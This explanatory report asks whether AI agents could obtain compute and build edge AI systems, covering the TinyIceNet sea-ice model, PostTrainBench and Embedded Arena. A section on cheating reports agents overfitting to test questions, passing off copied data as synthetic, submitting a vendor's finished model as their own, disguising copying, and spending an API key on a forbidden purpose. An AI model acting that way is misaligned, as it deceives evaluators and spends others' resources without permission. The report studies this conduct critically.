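# Could AI agents obtain computing power and build custom AI systems for small devices on their own?

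## What is being claimed, and what does building an edge AI system involve?

An edge AI system is a machine-learning model together with the device it runs on. The device sits where the data are collected, such as in a camera, satellite or wearable, rather than in a data centre. It analyses its sensor data and sends on the result or acts on it, so the raw data don't have to leave the device. *DeepEdgeSoC* (Al Koutayni, Reis and Stricker, 2023) gives three reasons for processing data on the device: a round trip to a data centre takes time, privacy law may restrict moving the data, and someone may intercept the data on the way. A fourth reason is limited bandwidth, which matters most in places like orbit, where sending data to the ground is expensive.

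An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, reading the result of each action before taking the next. Programmers already use agents to write, run and correct code, and much of the work of building an edge AI system is coding. It is harder to say whether an agent could build such a system from start to finish and also obtain the computing power to do so.

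### The prediction and its two readings

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 448* (9 March 2026) that in a couple of years (around spring 2028), agents might be "procuring compute resources to let them develop and distribute small AI systems" to any computing platform and for any purpose. Compute means computing power, which developers usually rent by the hour.

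Clark knows the subject firsthand and has a stake in it. He was a technology journalist and then policy director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the company put him in charge of a new institute for studying AI risks two days after the newsletter came out. In its announcement, Anthropic said that one of its core convictions is that AI development is accelerating, so Clark's forecast fits his employer's outlook.

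He wrote "might", gave no probability and cited no measurements for this step. He offered a judgement about one piece of research, a small model that maps sea ice. He thought the work looked trivial for a powerful modern AI system, which would need to choose a task, adapt an existing design to a chip, train it on a dataset and run some tests. The researchers describe their work in enough detail for a reader to check that judgement.

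The claim can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, a person sets the task and pays, and the agent does everything else. It designs and trains the model, buys compute with money and accounts the person has given it for that purpose (delegated procurement), and installs the model on the devices. On the strong reading, the agent also decides what to build and finds the resources itself. It might do so with permission, for instance if an owner let it spend what it earned, or it might obtain compute without anyone's permission (unauthorised procurement).

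Clark doesn't specify whose purposes the small systems would serve. He then describes AI systems that build edge devices to improve their own ability to sense and act on the physical world. This suggests the strong reading, although the economic boom he expects would require only the weak one. The weak reading is also much closer to current practice. Later in 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 481* on a benchmark that gives agents between $10 and $200 per task to spend on compute and data.

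"Distribute" is also a loose word. It could mean that an agent sends a new model over the network to cameras already installed in a warehouse, or that it gets a thousand new cameras bought and installed, which is a much bigger task.

On either reading, the agent must train a small specialised model, make it run on a particular chip, obtain and pay for compute, arrange for devices to be bought, installed and maintained, and do all of this reliably enough that no engineer has to stand by. On the strong reading, the agent must also choose the task, and paying for compute is much harder because it may start without a budget.

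### How a model fits into a small device

The models are neural networks. Each consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input such as an image. Training adjusts the numbers, example by example, until the outputs come close to the right answers. Inference means using the trained network on new data. Training happens on a powerful machine, in the simplest case only once, and the device then runs inference, perhaps several times a second for years.

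Small devices differ greatly in computing power and memory. A microcontroller, the cheap low-power chip in a thermostat or a toy, typically has a few hundred kilobytes of working memory and at most a few megabytes of storage. Nvidia's Jetson boards are far more powerful and include a small graphics processor (GPU). Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, whose prototype Clark describes in the same issue, want to put these boards beside traffic cameras to analyze the video there and send the results over the network instead of the video. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture to suit a particular computation.

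Whatever the chip, the weights have to fit, and their size follows from a simple formula:

weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The sea-ice model has about 146,600 parameters, which take up 586,400 bytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers or 146,600 bytes at 8 bits each. A language model with a billion parameters would need a gigabyte even at 8 bits each, which is too much for any microcontroller.

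The formula gives a minimum, because a network also needs memory for its intermediate results. The first layer of the sea-ice model turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into 16 filtered versions. That makes 4.2 million numbers, or 4.2 megabytes at one byte each, nearly 29 times the size of all the weights. A microcontroller could therefore have room to store the model but not enough memory to hold the first layer's entire output at once.

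Engineers have three standard methods for making a network smaller. Pruning removes parts that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Quantization keeps the network's shape and stores its numbers with fewer bits, by this rule:

quantized value = round(x / scale) + zero point

Here x is the original weight, the scale is the gap between neighbouring values that the rounded weight can take, and the zero point is the whole number that stands for zero. Suppose the weights of a layer lie between −0.8 and 1.2. Eight bits offer the values 0 to 255, so the scale is 2.0 / 255, or about 0.00784, and the zero point is 0.8 / 0.00784, or 102. A weight of 0.300 becomes round(38.25) + 102 = 140. Converting it back gives (140 − 102) × 0.00784, or about 0.298. An error of 0.002 in one weight is harmless, but a network adds up thousands of products of such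 weights, and removing one bit roughly doubles the scale. The fixed-point numbers common on FPGAs are the special case in which the zero point is zero and the scale is a power of two.

Engineers can round the weights of a finished network, which is called post-training quantization. They can also train the network with the rounding in place, so that it learns weights that still work when rounded. This is called quantization-aware training. Training follows the slope of the error, but a rounding function is flat between its steps, so the slope would be zero almost everywhere and the network would learn nothing. The software that Al Koutayni and colleagues wrote for DeepEdgeSoC therefore rounds the numbers when it computes an output and ignores the rounding when it computes the corrections to the weights.

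Shrinking a network can make it less accurate. In Al Koutayni's (2025) work on a face detector for the same type of FPGA that the sea-ice model uses, cutting the network from 1.01 million parameters to 98,150 lowered its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 98.65% to 91.59%. Rounding the remaining weights to seven bits after training did not lower the score further, and it rose slightly to 91.73%. By the memory formula, the two steps together reduced the weights from about 4 megabytes to 86 kilobytes. Whether losing seven points of accuracy is acceptable depends on what the detector is for.

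### TinyIceNet, step by step

Al Koutayni, Selim and colleagues (2026) at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence built the sea-ice model, which they describe in *TinyIceNet*. Ships in polar waters need to know how old the ice ahead of them is, since older ice is generally thicker. Satellite radar can image ice in darkness and through cloud, but the satellite sends its images to the ground, where people and computers interpret them. TinyIceNet would interpret the images on board, and the satellite would send down a finished map.

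The saving in data could be large. A scene in the team's dataset measures roughly 5,000 × 5,000 pixels in two channels, which comes to 100 megabytes if each value takes two bytes. A map of 512 × 512 pixels, with three bits per pixel for the type of ice, takes about 98 kilobytes, or about a thousandth as much. The coarser grid accounts for a factor of about 95 in that reduction, because each pixel is some 800 metres across in the map, compared with 80 in the scene.

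Defining the task took judgement. The team chose to predict the age of the ice, but not how much of the sea it covers or how large the floes are, which navigators also want to know. It also chose to use only radar data. Earlier research had found that dropping the other inputs lowers accuracy by about 12%, mainly because the network loses microwave measurements of the surface's brightness temperature. The team accepted this because those inputs come from other sources and would not be available on board the satellite. An agent would need to know, or find out, which instruments the satellite carries and which errors a ship's captain can tolerate.

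Al Koutayni and colleagues used a public dataset instead of collecting their own data. It contains 533 radar scenes from the Canadian and Greenlandic Arctic, 513 for training and 20 for testing. Stokholm, Buus-Hinkler and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AutoICE Challenge* that the labels come from ice charts. Professional analysts at the Canadian and Greenland ice services interpret satellite images and draw these charts by hand, outlining areas of similar ice. The organisers matched each chart with a radar image taken within 5 or 15 minutes of it, depending on the service.

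The labels are good but far from exact. Studies that Stokholm and colleagues cite suggest that analysts' estimates of ice concentration, the share of the sea under ice, differ by 20% on average and by up to 60%. Those figures are for concentration, but the same analysts also judge the ice's age from the same images. The outlines also cover large areas, and each pixel inherits its area's label without being judged individually. Training treats every pixel's label as equally valid.

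After the charts were drawn, people did more work before training began. The description of the *Ready-To-Train AI4Arctic Sea Ice Challenge Test Dataset* says its makers had already reduced the images from 40-metre to 80-metre pixels, put the values on a common scale, converted the charts into label maps, dealt with missing values and aligned the masks that hide land. A panel of experts, two of them from the ice-charting services' international working group, had helped design the scoring. An agent repeating the project today would download the results of all this work in an afternoon. If its task had no comparable archive of charts built up over years, it would need another source of labels, which may well be people.

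The team then designed the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. They started from the U-Net, a common design for labelling every pixel of an image, and made it smaller. Eight layers of 3×3-pixel filters reduce the image from 512 pixels a side to 64 and increase the number of channels from 2 to 64. A single step then enlarges the result eightfold, and a small final layer picks the most likely type of ice for each pixel.

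The size of the network follows from this description. A layer of 3 × 3 filters that turns *a* channels into *b* channels has 9 × *a* × *b* weights. The eight layers have 145,440 weights in total, and the last layer has 448. Adding a few correction terms per channel brings the sum to 146,599, which agrees with the published 146.6 thousand. The three layers that turn 64 channels into 64 contain three quarters of the weights, so anyone who wanted to shrink the model further would start with them.

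A full U-Net also has skip connections, which copy fine detail from the early layers to the late ones. They use extra memory because the device has to keep the early results until the late layers need them. Al Koutayni and colleagues left them out, reasoning that radar scenes of sea ice contain little fine detail and that other researchers had found skip connections of little use in similar satellite images. They report no run with the connections in place, so the choice is based on an analogy with that earlier work, a reasonable one that an experienced engineer would know to draw.

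The team reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the pixels the model assigns to a class that belong to it, recall (R) is the share of the class's pixels that the model finds, and F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R). TinyIceNet reaches 75.2%. A larger network from the team that won the AutoICE competition, with 488,200 parameters, reached 75.1% from radar alone. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because Al Koutayni and colleagues scored their model on scenes they had shrunk to 512 × 512 pixels, while entrants to the competition had to produce maps with 80-metre pixels. Still, TinyIceNet seems to lose little performance with less than a third of the parameters.

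Training is the most mechanical step of all. The team used one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that anyone can buy for a desktop computer, and standard settings. Clark's summary gives 500 training iterations, but that is the length of a single round, and the team ran 200 rounds. With 32 scenes in each iteration, the network saw 3.2 million scenes, which means that it met each of the 503 training scenes some 6,400 times, flipped, rotated or rescaled at random. (The team held ten scenes back to decide which version of the network to keep.)

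Al Koutayni and colleagues give no training time. By a common rule of thumb, a training pass takes about three times the arithmetic of an inference. At the card's measured speed of 764.8 inferences a second, one training run would then take about three and a half hours. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, and the team needed more than one run. Even so, training a model like this takes little compute.

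With quantization the trouble began. The full-precision network scored 75.2%. When the team rounded the finished weights to ten bits, the score fell to 70.2%. At nine bits it was 43.5%, at eight bits 24.3% and at seven bits 13.2%, at which point the map is useless. The team then trained the network with eight-bit rounding in place, and the score came back to 75.2%. (It was in fact 0.05 points higher than at full precision, which on 20 test scenes means nothing.)

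By contrast, rounding to seven bits did not harm the face detector, although it ran on the same type of chip and the two papers share a lead author. The detector kept its intermediate results at 32 bits, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody could have predicted the outcome from a rule of thumb; someone had to test it. The sea-ice score is also four points down at 20 bits, where rounding the weights should have no noticeable effect. The paper doesn't explain this drop, and a careful engineer would want to know the cause. The team's procedure was to round first, because that is quick, and to retrain if the loss was substantial. An agent can follow that procedure as long as someone has told it what counts as substantial.

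The next step is converting the model for the chip, where the expertise required is easiest to overlook. Software called a toolchain, usually supplied by the chip's vendor, turns the model into something the chip can run. For an FPGA, it has to produce a circuit rather than a program. TinyIceNet was converted with DeepEdgeSoC, a library of ready-made C++ building blocks that the vendor's software translates into circuits. Each layer of the network gets its own part of the chip, and pixels stream through the layers as on a production line.

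This arrangement avoids having to hold all 4.2 million intermediate numbers at once. A 3 × 3 filter needs only three lines of the picture at a time, so the second layer has to hold 16 channels × 3 lines × 512 pixels, or 24,576 numbers. The designer chooses how many multiplications each layer does at once. Doing more makes the layer faster but uses more of the chip. Where an ordinary layer slowed down the whole system, the team replaced it with a variant that produces several output channels in parallel. The finished design uses 57% of the chip's logic cells and 14% of its memory blocks.

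Three of the people behind TinyIceNet had also written DeepEdgeSoC, because getting networks onto FPGAs took so much time and effort. Even with DeepEdgeSoC, Al Koutayni and colleagues point out, any change to a layer means generating the whole circuit again. The ordinary processor cores that share the chip with the FPGA circuits need a separate program, and there is no single way to write it. The 32-bit version of one of their example networks, which recognises German traffic signs, needed 545 memory blocks on a board that has 280. The work Clark found trivial was done by people who had spent years building the tools that made it look so. An agent can use the same tools, but it is unclear how far it would get with a chip that lacks them.

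In the last step, the team ran the network on three devices and measured speed, power and energy per scene. Engineers call measurements like these, along with memory use, temperature and error logs, hardware feedback when they go back to whoever is improving the design. An agent can request and read this feedback, but somebody still has to own the board, plug it in and attach a meter.

### Why the slowest chip suits a satellite

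The measurements look strange at first, since the device that comes out best for a satellite is more than a hundred times slower than the fastest. The third formula explains it:

average power = energy per inference × inferences per second

The formula gives a result in watts when energy is in joules. Clark's figures for speed and energy match the paper's, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

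| Device | Scenes per second | Energy per scene | Power at full speed | Power at one scene per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (desktop graphics card) | 764.8 | 228.7 mJ | 175 W | 0.23 W |
| Jetson AGX Xavier (embedded GPU) | 47.9 | 1,218.5 mJ | 58 W | 1.22 W |
| ZCU102 (FPGA) | 7 | 113.6 mJ | 0.8 W | 0.11 W |

A satellite has no use for 765 scenes a second. One scene is about 400 kilometres long (5,000 pixels of 80 metres), and a satellite in low orbit passes over some 7 kilometres of ground per second, so a new scene arrives about once a minute. The FPGA deals with it in a seventh of a second. All the speed beyond that is wasted, and what remains to compare is the energy each device takes for the same work. Here the FPGA needs half as much as the desktop card and less than a tenth as much as the Jetson. Nor does the satellite have to carry a power supply that can deliver 175 watts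 in bursts. (The comparison of 175 watts with 0.8 exaggerates the FPGA's advantage, because at full speed the graphics card is also doing 109 times as much work.)

The figures in the table may leave out idle power, the power a device draws while doing nothing. The TinyIceNet paper does not state whether they do, but in the face-detector paper Al Koutayni subtracts idle power before calculating the energy per image. If the TinyIceNet figures also leave it out, every device draws more than the table shows. At one scene a minute, the FPGA would be idle more than 99% of the time, so idle power would matter far more than anything in the table.

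The Jetson's result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper. In that paper, the same type of board used a quarter of the energy of a desktop card, 217 millijoules per image against 875, but here it uses five times as much as the desktop card. The two papers used different desktop cards and networks. However, the Jetson's power at full speed works out at 12 watts in the earlier paper and 58 in this one, and I suspect the software or the measurement method more than the chip. The FPGA needed the least energy in both papers, so it is probably still the right choice of device.

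TinyIceNet has not flown on a satellite or aircraft. Al Koutayni and colleagues ran it on the ZCU102, a laboratory evaluation board, and list trials on either as future work. They used prepared radar images, whereas a satellite would first have to turn its own radar echoes into images of the right size and scale. They trained the network on a workstation, and grants from the European Union and the German government covered part of the project. The work on which Clark based his forecast therefore involved two of the five abilities, training a small model and fitting it to a chip, while people supplied the task, the labels, the tools and the money.

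## Can AI agents train small specialised models without help?

Training was the most mechanical step of the sea-ice project, so one would expect agents to manage it alone first. Several groups have tested whether they can, though mostly by having them train language models rather than networks that process sensor data. The fullest measurements come from the *PostTrainBench* benchmark (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

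### How the test works

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text of all kinds, which gives it a lot of general knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into a model that follows instructions and does chosen tasks well. (Post-training quantization, despite its name, is not part of this stage.) In PostTrainBench, an agent carries out the second stage.

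The agent gets one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Google's Gemma 3. It also gets ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres, open internet access and the name of one test the model should do well on. It gets no training data, starter code or advice on method, and its instructions forbid it to ask a person for feedback. It may not train on the test's own questions, change the scoring script or start from any other model.

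There are seven such tests, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming, function calling, creative writing and medical dialogue. With four base models, that makes 28 combinations. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each, or 84 runs per agent, and combined the results in a weighted average:

weight of a test = 1 / (makers' score − base model's score), scaled so that the weights add up to 1

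The makers' score is the score of the versions released by Alibaba, Hugging Face and Google. Tests on which the makers gained little count for more, so competition mathematics and science together make up 45% of the total, and function calling only 7.5%.

In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 to write Python functions. It first tested the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none of them. It then searched the web for a set of programming exercises and wrote a training script, with a filter that removed any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes with 38% done. At the logged speed, the full run would have taken about 15 hours, and an engineer watching the progress bar would have stopped it within minutes.

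The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run. When the scoring software could not load the result, the agent traced the fault to a missing configuration file and downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7% of the problems, and another round with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. All this took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees. The makers' versions of the four models average 71.5% on the same test.

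### The scores, and what they are worth

In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before further training, and the makers' own versions scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, so agents were improving fast.

Still, the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% is less impressive than it sounds. Base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format. On the multiple-choice science questions, they scored 8.5%, when guessing would give 25%. Training by Opus 4.6 raised their score to 25.5%, which is no better than guessing, yet this improvement accounts for about a quarter of the agent's total gain. Rank and colleagues also tested the base models with a few worked examples in their prompts, without training them. The models scored 18.1%, and no agent consistently beat that.

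Newer agents have scored higher. The version of *PostTrainBench* published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) compared newer agents on the same seven tests and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9%. TrainExplorer itself, a system of several cooperating agents, reached 39.0%. The best agent in March had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the makers' own versions, and by November the best had closed 72%. The newer gains are also harder to attribute to formatting. Models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol solve 69.5% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 45.0% for base models given worked examples, and they score 30.1% on the science questions, which is finally better than guessing.

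All these figures come from the original set of tests. Version 1.2 of the benchmark, whose judging rules date from September 2026, drops function calling, and its scores can't be compared with the older ones. Both the average and the makers' score used as the yardstick depend on which tests are included. As a rough illustration of how much one test can matter, the right-hand column below gives the published results recalculated without function calling, with the other six weights scaled up to fill the gap.

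| Who trained the models | All seven tests | Without function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Nobody (base models with worked examples) | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 31.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 31.5% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 34.8% |
| The makers | 51.1% | 48.4% |

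Without the function-calling test, the March leader falls slightly behind a prompt with worked examples. Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol because Kimi did badly at function calling (9.7%) and well elsewhere. The right-hand column shows that comparing scores on the original and version 1.2 can't establish whether agents have improved. It doesn't predict scores on version 1.2, which may differ from the original in other ways.

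### Narrow tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fairly describes the final score as a measure of an agent's broad competence in post-training. But each run produces a model for one task, and most edge systems only need to do one task. For these systems, the individual test scores are more informative than the average, and the function-calling score is the most informative.

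In this test, the model reads a request in ordinary language and a description of a software function, then has to write the function call with exactly the right values. A voice-controlled lamp does something similar when it turns a spoken request for less light in the kitchen into a command that names the room and the brightness. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to score 89% on the test, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, which the company had trained for tool use.

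The 89% was an exceptional result, since the same agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged only 30.8% on function calling over all its runs. The public copy of this test labels its questions and answers as training data, and the agent trained on them with three of the four base models. When the benchmark's judge catches this, the run is given the untrained model's score, which lowers the average. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the judge's check. The label could lead any agent to train on the test, which may be why version 1.2 leaves it out, though by then scores were also close to the maximum.

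Later results give stronger evidence for the function-calling win. Across all four base models, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 94.4% on function calling and TrainExplorer 92.0%, compared with 85.0% for the makers' own versions. The evidence is much weaker for a third win that Rank and colleagues report, in which an agent brought Gemma 3 to 33% on the science questions, against 31% for Google's version. That difference is about nine answers out of 448, and chance alone moves a score by about that much, although Rank and colleagues call the gain substantial.

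Even the solid wins don't show that agents train models better than people do. The makers wanted a general assistant that could also chat, write code and refuse dangerous requests, and they spent thousands of GPU hours on it. A fair comparison would be with a team of engineers who spent ten hours on function calling alone, but nobody has tried this. Still, the comparison with the makers' model is the practical one for someone who wants a specialised model, because the alternative to using an agent is often to download the general model and use it unchanged.

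Function calling suits agents because every answer is clearly right or wrong and the internet has plenty of training examples. Agents have made much less progress where a model needs an ability it lacks. TrainExplorer's models solve 11.4% of the competition problems, compared with 29.2% for the makers' versions, and score 34.7% in creative writing, compared with 70.2%.

### How agents work, and how TrainExplorer changes it

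Every agent in the March results used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model being trained sees questions with good answers and its weights are adjusted to make such answers more likely. Only Claude models also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained produces its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Otherwise the agents rewrote the same script up to ten times with different data or settings.

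Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex also typically stopped after two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues then raised the limit to 20 hours, but agents often stopped well before the tenth hour, and the team abandoned the experiment. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on teaching models to train other models, cites a similar finding by Lim and colleagues that agents repeatedly fix their code and rerun the training but rarely change their initial strategy.

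TrainExplorer, by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, tries to correct this habit. Before any training, a planning agent searches a library of summaries of more than 300 research papers and lists methods that suit the task, the model and the time available. Three other agents then work in a loop. The first picks an earlier experiment and proposes one change to either the data or the training. The second writes the code and runs it. The third compares the new model's score and individual answers with those of its predecessor and records what the change did. An ordinary agent often changes several things at once, so it cannot tell which change helped.

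The underlying model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% on its own in Anthropic's Claude Code software and 39.0% as part of TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for GLM-5.2 on its own. Both parts of the design seem to contribute. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%, which fell to 32.5% without the planning and to 34.2% when the agents could change several things at once. TrainExplorer's developers made these measurements themselves, and about half of the drop in the average score without planning came from two heavily weighted tests, competition mathematics and medical dialogue.

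TrainExplorer had no human help during a run, but people had already decided how to screen papers for the library, by citations and the standing of the journal or conference, and had divided the work among the agents. The same paper lists two other systems with this kind of built-in help. AutoTrainess, which gives an agent ready-made interfaces based on human experience of training, raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%. With ANDES, which supplies a tool for producing training data, the older GLM-4.7 reached 33.4%, compared with 7.5% in the March results, the same score as the untrained models. The two GLM-4.7 scores come from different software set-ups, so the tool may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is larger than the one between most generations of models. As with the FPGA library behind TinyIceNet, an agent can now reuse the experts' work without further help from them.

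The next step is to train the agents themselves for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lets agents run post-training experiments, filters the records, and fine-tunes agents on what remains. If that succeeds, hand-built tools will need to supply less of the expertise.

### Cheating

Some agents raised their scores by means other than better training. In early trials, when the rules were less explicit, OpenAI's Codex agent altered the scoring software to inflate its results, and a Claude agent downloaded a developer's finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added a judge, another AI agent that checks each run's code for test data and forbidden models. Any run it flags receives the untrained model's score.

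The stricter rules did not end the cheating. Agents acknowledged the ban on test data in their notes, yet the judge raised 23 flags against five of the agents added later. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times, noting in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 trained on copied programming problems that it had labelled as synthetic. After several failed training attempts, it also submitted Alibaba's finished Qwen3 as its own work and explained why in the script. Opus 4.6 changed only the function names in copied problems, which makes the copying harder to detect. In other runs, it looked up which function-calling questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples to match them.

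OpenAI's models grade the writing test, so the agents received a key to an OpenAI account, to be used for grading only. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key and looked for public data instead. Around the seventh hour, after a string of failed runs, it used the key to generate the data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was by then no longer in the text the model could see. This was a small case of unauthorised procurement, because the agent spent somebody else's money on a service it had no permission to buy. Version 1.2 has separate rules for judging how agents use such keys.

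The evidence is thin for Rank and colleagues' conclusion that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules. Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in March and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The worst cases from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max followed hours of failure, which suggests that agents also cheat when they are stuck. The worry about detection is better supported. Rank and colleagues admit that the judge can miss cheating or raise false alarms, and renamed functions show that cheating is getting harder to spot.

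Even agents that follow the rules may get scores that are a little too high. The script they use to check their progress runs the target test itself, so an agent that tries ten versions of a model and submits the best has fitted its choice to that test. The TinyIceNet team avoided this by choosing its network on scenes that were not in the test. The difference may be only a point or two for a language model on a leaderboard, but a model that works only on the test is useless in a factory camera, and the owner will find out only after installing it.

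### From language models to sensors

By the memory formula in the last section, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. That fits on a recent phone, but a microcontroller with 2 megabytes of storage could hold only a thousandth of it. TinyIceNet has about 27,000 times fewer parameters than that model, so the models in PostTrainBench are small only by the standards of language models. They represent one kind of edge system, a phone or similarly powerful device that handles text or speech, and even there somebody must still make the model run on the chip.

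Training a network like TinyIceNet is easier than post-training in some ways and harder in others. It is easier partly because training runs are short. One run took perhaps three and a half hours on a desktop graphics card, so an agent with ten hours on an H100 could try several networks, or dozens if the models were even smaller. Methods for sorting or labelling images are also at least as well documented online as supervised fine-tuning, which Rank and colleagues think agents find easy because the agents' training data contain so many examples of it.

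Other differences make training a small specialised model harder. A base model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, and much of what the agents achieved was bringing out abilities it already had. A small network for radar images starts without such abilities and must learn from labelled examples, which hardly exist for many tasks. The agent must also design the network. PostTrainBench fixes the number and arrangement of the layers, whereas the TinyIceNet team's main contribution was deciding which parts of a U-Net to remove.

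Results from Kaggle, a website that runs data-science contests, come closer to this kind of work. MLE-bench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues discuss, turns 75 Kaggle contests into tasks for agents. By 2025, agents with elaborate supporting software had performed well enough to win a medal in up to 47% of them. The agents choose or build the network themselves, but the contests supply labelled data and a score, and the labels are often the most expensive part of the work.

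In all these tests, people supplied more than the word "autonomous" suggests. PostTrainBench provides the base model, a computer with the main software installed, and a GPU that costs up to $30 per run to rent. Most importantly, it defines success. For the medical test, Rank and colleagues selected 245 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench that had at least five turns and met their criteria for completeness, which gave the agent a score to improve. A warehouse owner who wants a camera that spots damaged parcels has no such score. Someone has to photograph parcels, decide which dents count as damage, hold some pictures back from training, and choose how many missed parcels are acceptable for each false alarm. An agent might do part of this work well, but PostTrainBench doesn't test that because it starts after the work is finished.

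## Can AI agents make a model run on a particular chip?

An accurate neural network may still not run on a small device, because the chip may have too little memory or may not support one of the network's operations. Before there were AI agents, engineers automated part of the work of fitting networks to chips with neural architecture search, in which a program generates many candidate networks, estimates how well each would work on the chip and keeps the best. MCUNet (2020) and μNAS (2021) applied this method to microcontrollers, but trying so many networks is slow. *AutoMCU* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that μNAS needed 174 or 257 hours on a graphics card, depending on the memory limit, to find a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

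The search also produces only a network, but a device needs a complete program. Someone still has to convert the network for the chip, write the code that reads the camera or microphone, and debug the device if it hangs. An agent could in principle do all of this because it can edit any of the files and read the error messages.

### How Embedded Arena works

In *Embedded Arena*, Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real microcontrollers. The team, from the University of Washington and two other universities, connected the boards to a computer that compiles whatever the agent submits, writes it to the chip, runs it and returns the results.

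The tests used three chips. The MAX78000 has a built-in circuit for neural networks, but it supports few operations and holds at most 442 kilobytes of weights. The STM32N6 has room for 4.2 megabytes and supports more operations. The ESP32-S3 is a microcontroller with Wi-Fi. The agents ran on six language models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller model from each of the same three companies. In each run, an agent could make up to ten attempts, with up to 30 tool calls per attempt.

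Zhang and colleagues write every task as the same optimisation problem:

s* = the s that minimises f(M(s, h)), provided that Φ(s, h) = 1

Here s is whatever the agent submits, such as a network, a program or both, and h is the list of the chip's limits. Φ is 1 if the program builds, boots and does the required work, and 0 if it doesn't. M is the set of measurements from the device, and f turns them into one number to minimize, such as the peak current. When a higher value is better, as with accuracy, f is the negative of that value. If none of the ten attempts works, the score is infinite, which is the worst possible score, even if the network is accurate.

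The agents worked with three levels of information. With "score only", an agent learned whether its attempt worked and what value of f it reached. With "documentation", it also received data sheets and manuals that experts had selected. With "hardware feedback", it also received memory use, error logs and other measurements from the board.

The paper's success rates are shares of attempts. An engineer needs only one working program, so the table below also counts the runs that produced at least one. Every rate for a single model is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each comes from one run of ten attempts. Small differences between rates therefore mean little.

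| Task | Score only | Documentation | Hardware feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, MAX78000 | 0% (0 of 12 runs) | 3.3% (1 of 12) | 27.5% (6 of 12) |
| Speech, STM32N6 | 16.7% (4 of 12) | 19.2% (5 of 12) | 36.7% (7 of 12) |
| Peak current, MAX78000 | 15.9% (3 of 6) | 38.3% (4 of 6) | 46.7% (5 of 6) |
| Energy, MAX78000 | 25.0% (3 of 6) | 38.3% (4 of 6) | 68.3% (6 of 6) |
| Temperature at room conditions, ESP32-S3 | 13.3% (3 of 6) | 10.0% (3 of 6) | 26.7% (4 of 6) |
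| Temperature on a warm surface, ESP32-S3 | 10.0% (2 of 6) | 16.7% (1 of 6) | 33.3% (4 of 6) |

Altogether, 32 of 48 runs with hardware feedback produced a working program, compared with 18 with documentation and 15 with the score only.

### Object detection and speech

In the object-detection task, the agent received YOLO11, a widely used detector, and COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. It had to derive a network that fit into 442 kilobytes. In each attempt, it could train that network for up to an hour on a data-centre GPU.

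The score is a strict form of mean average precision. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the overlap with the true box decides whether the box counts:

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Average precision summarises precision and recall over all levels of the detector's confidence. COCO's version averages this over all object types and ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A slightly misplaced box therefore counts as correct at the lower thresholds but not at the higher ones.

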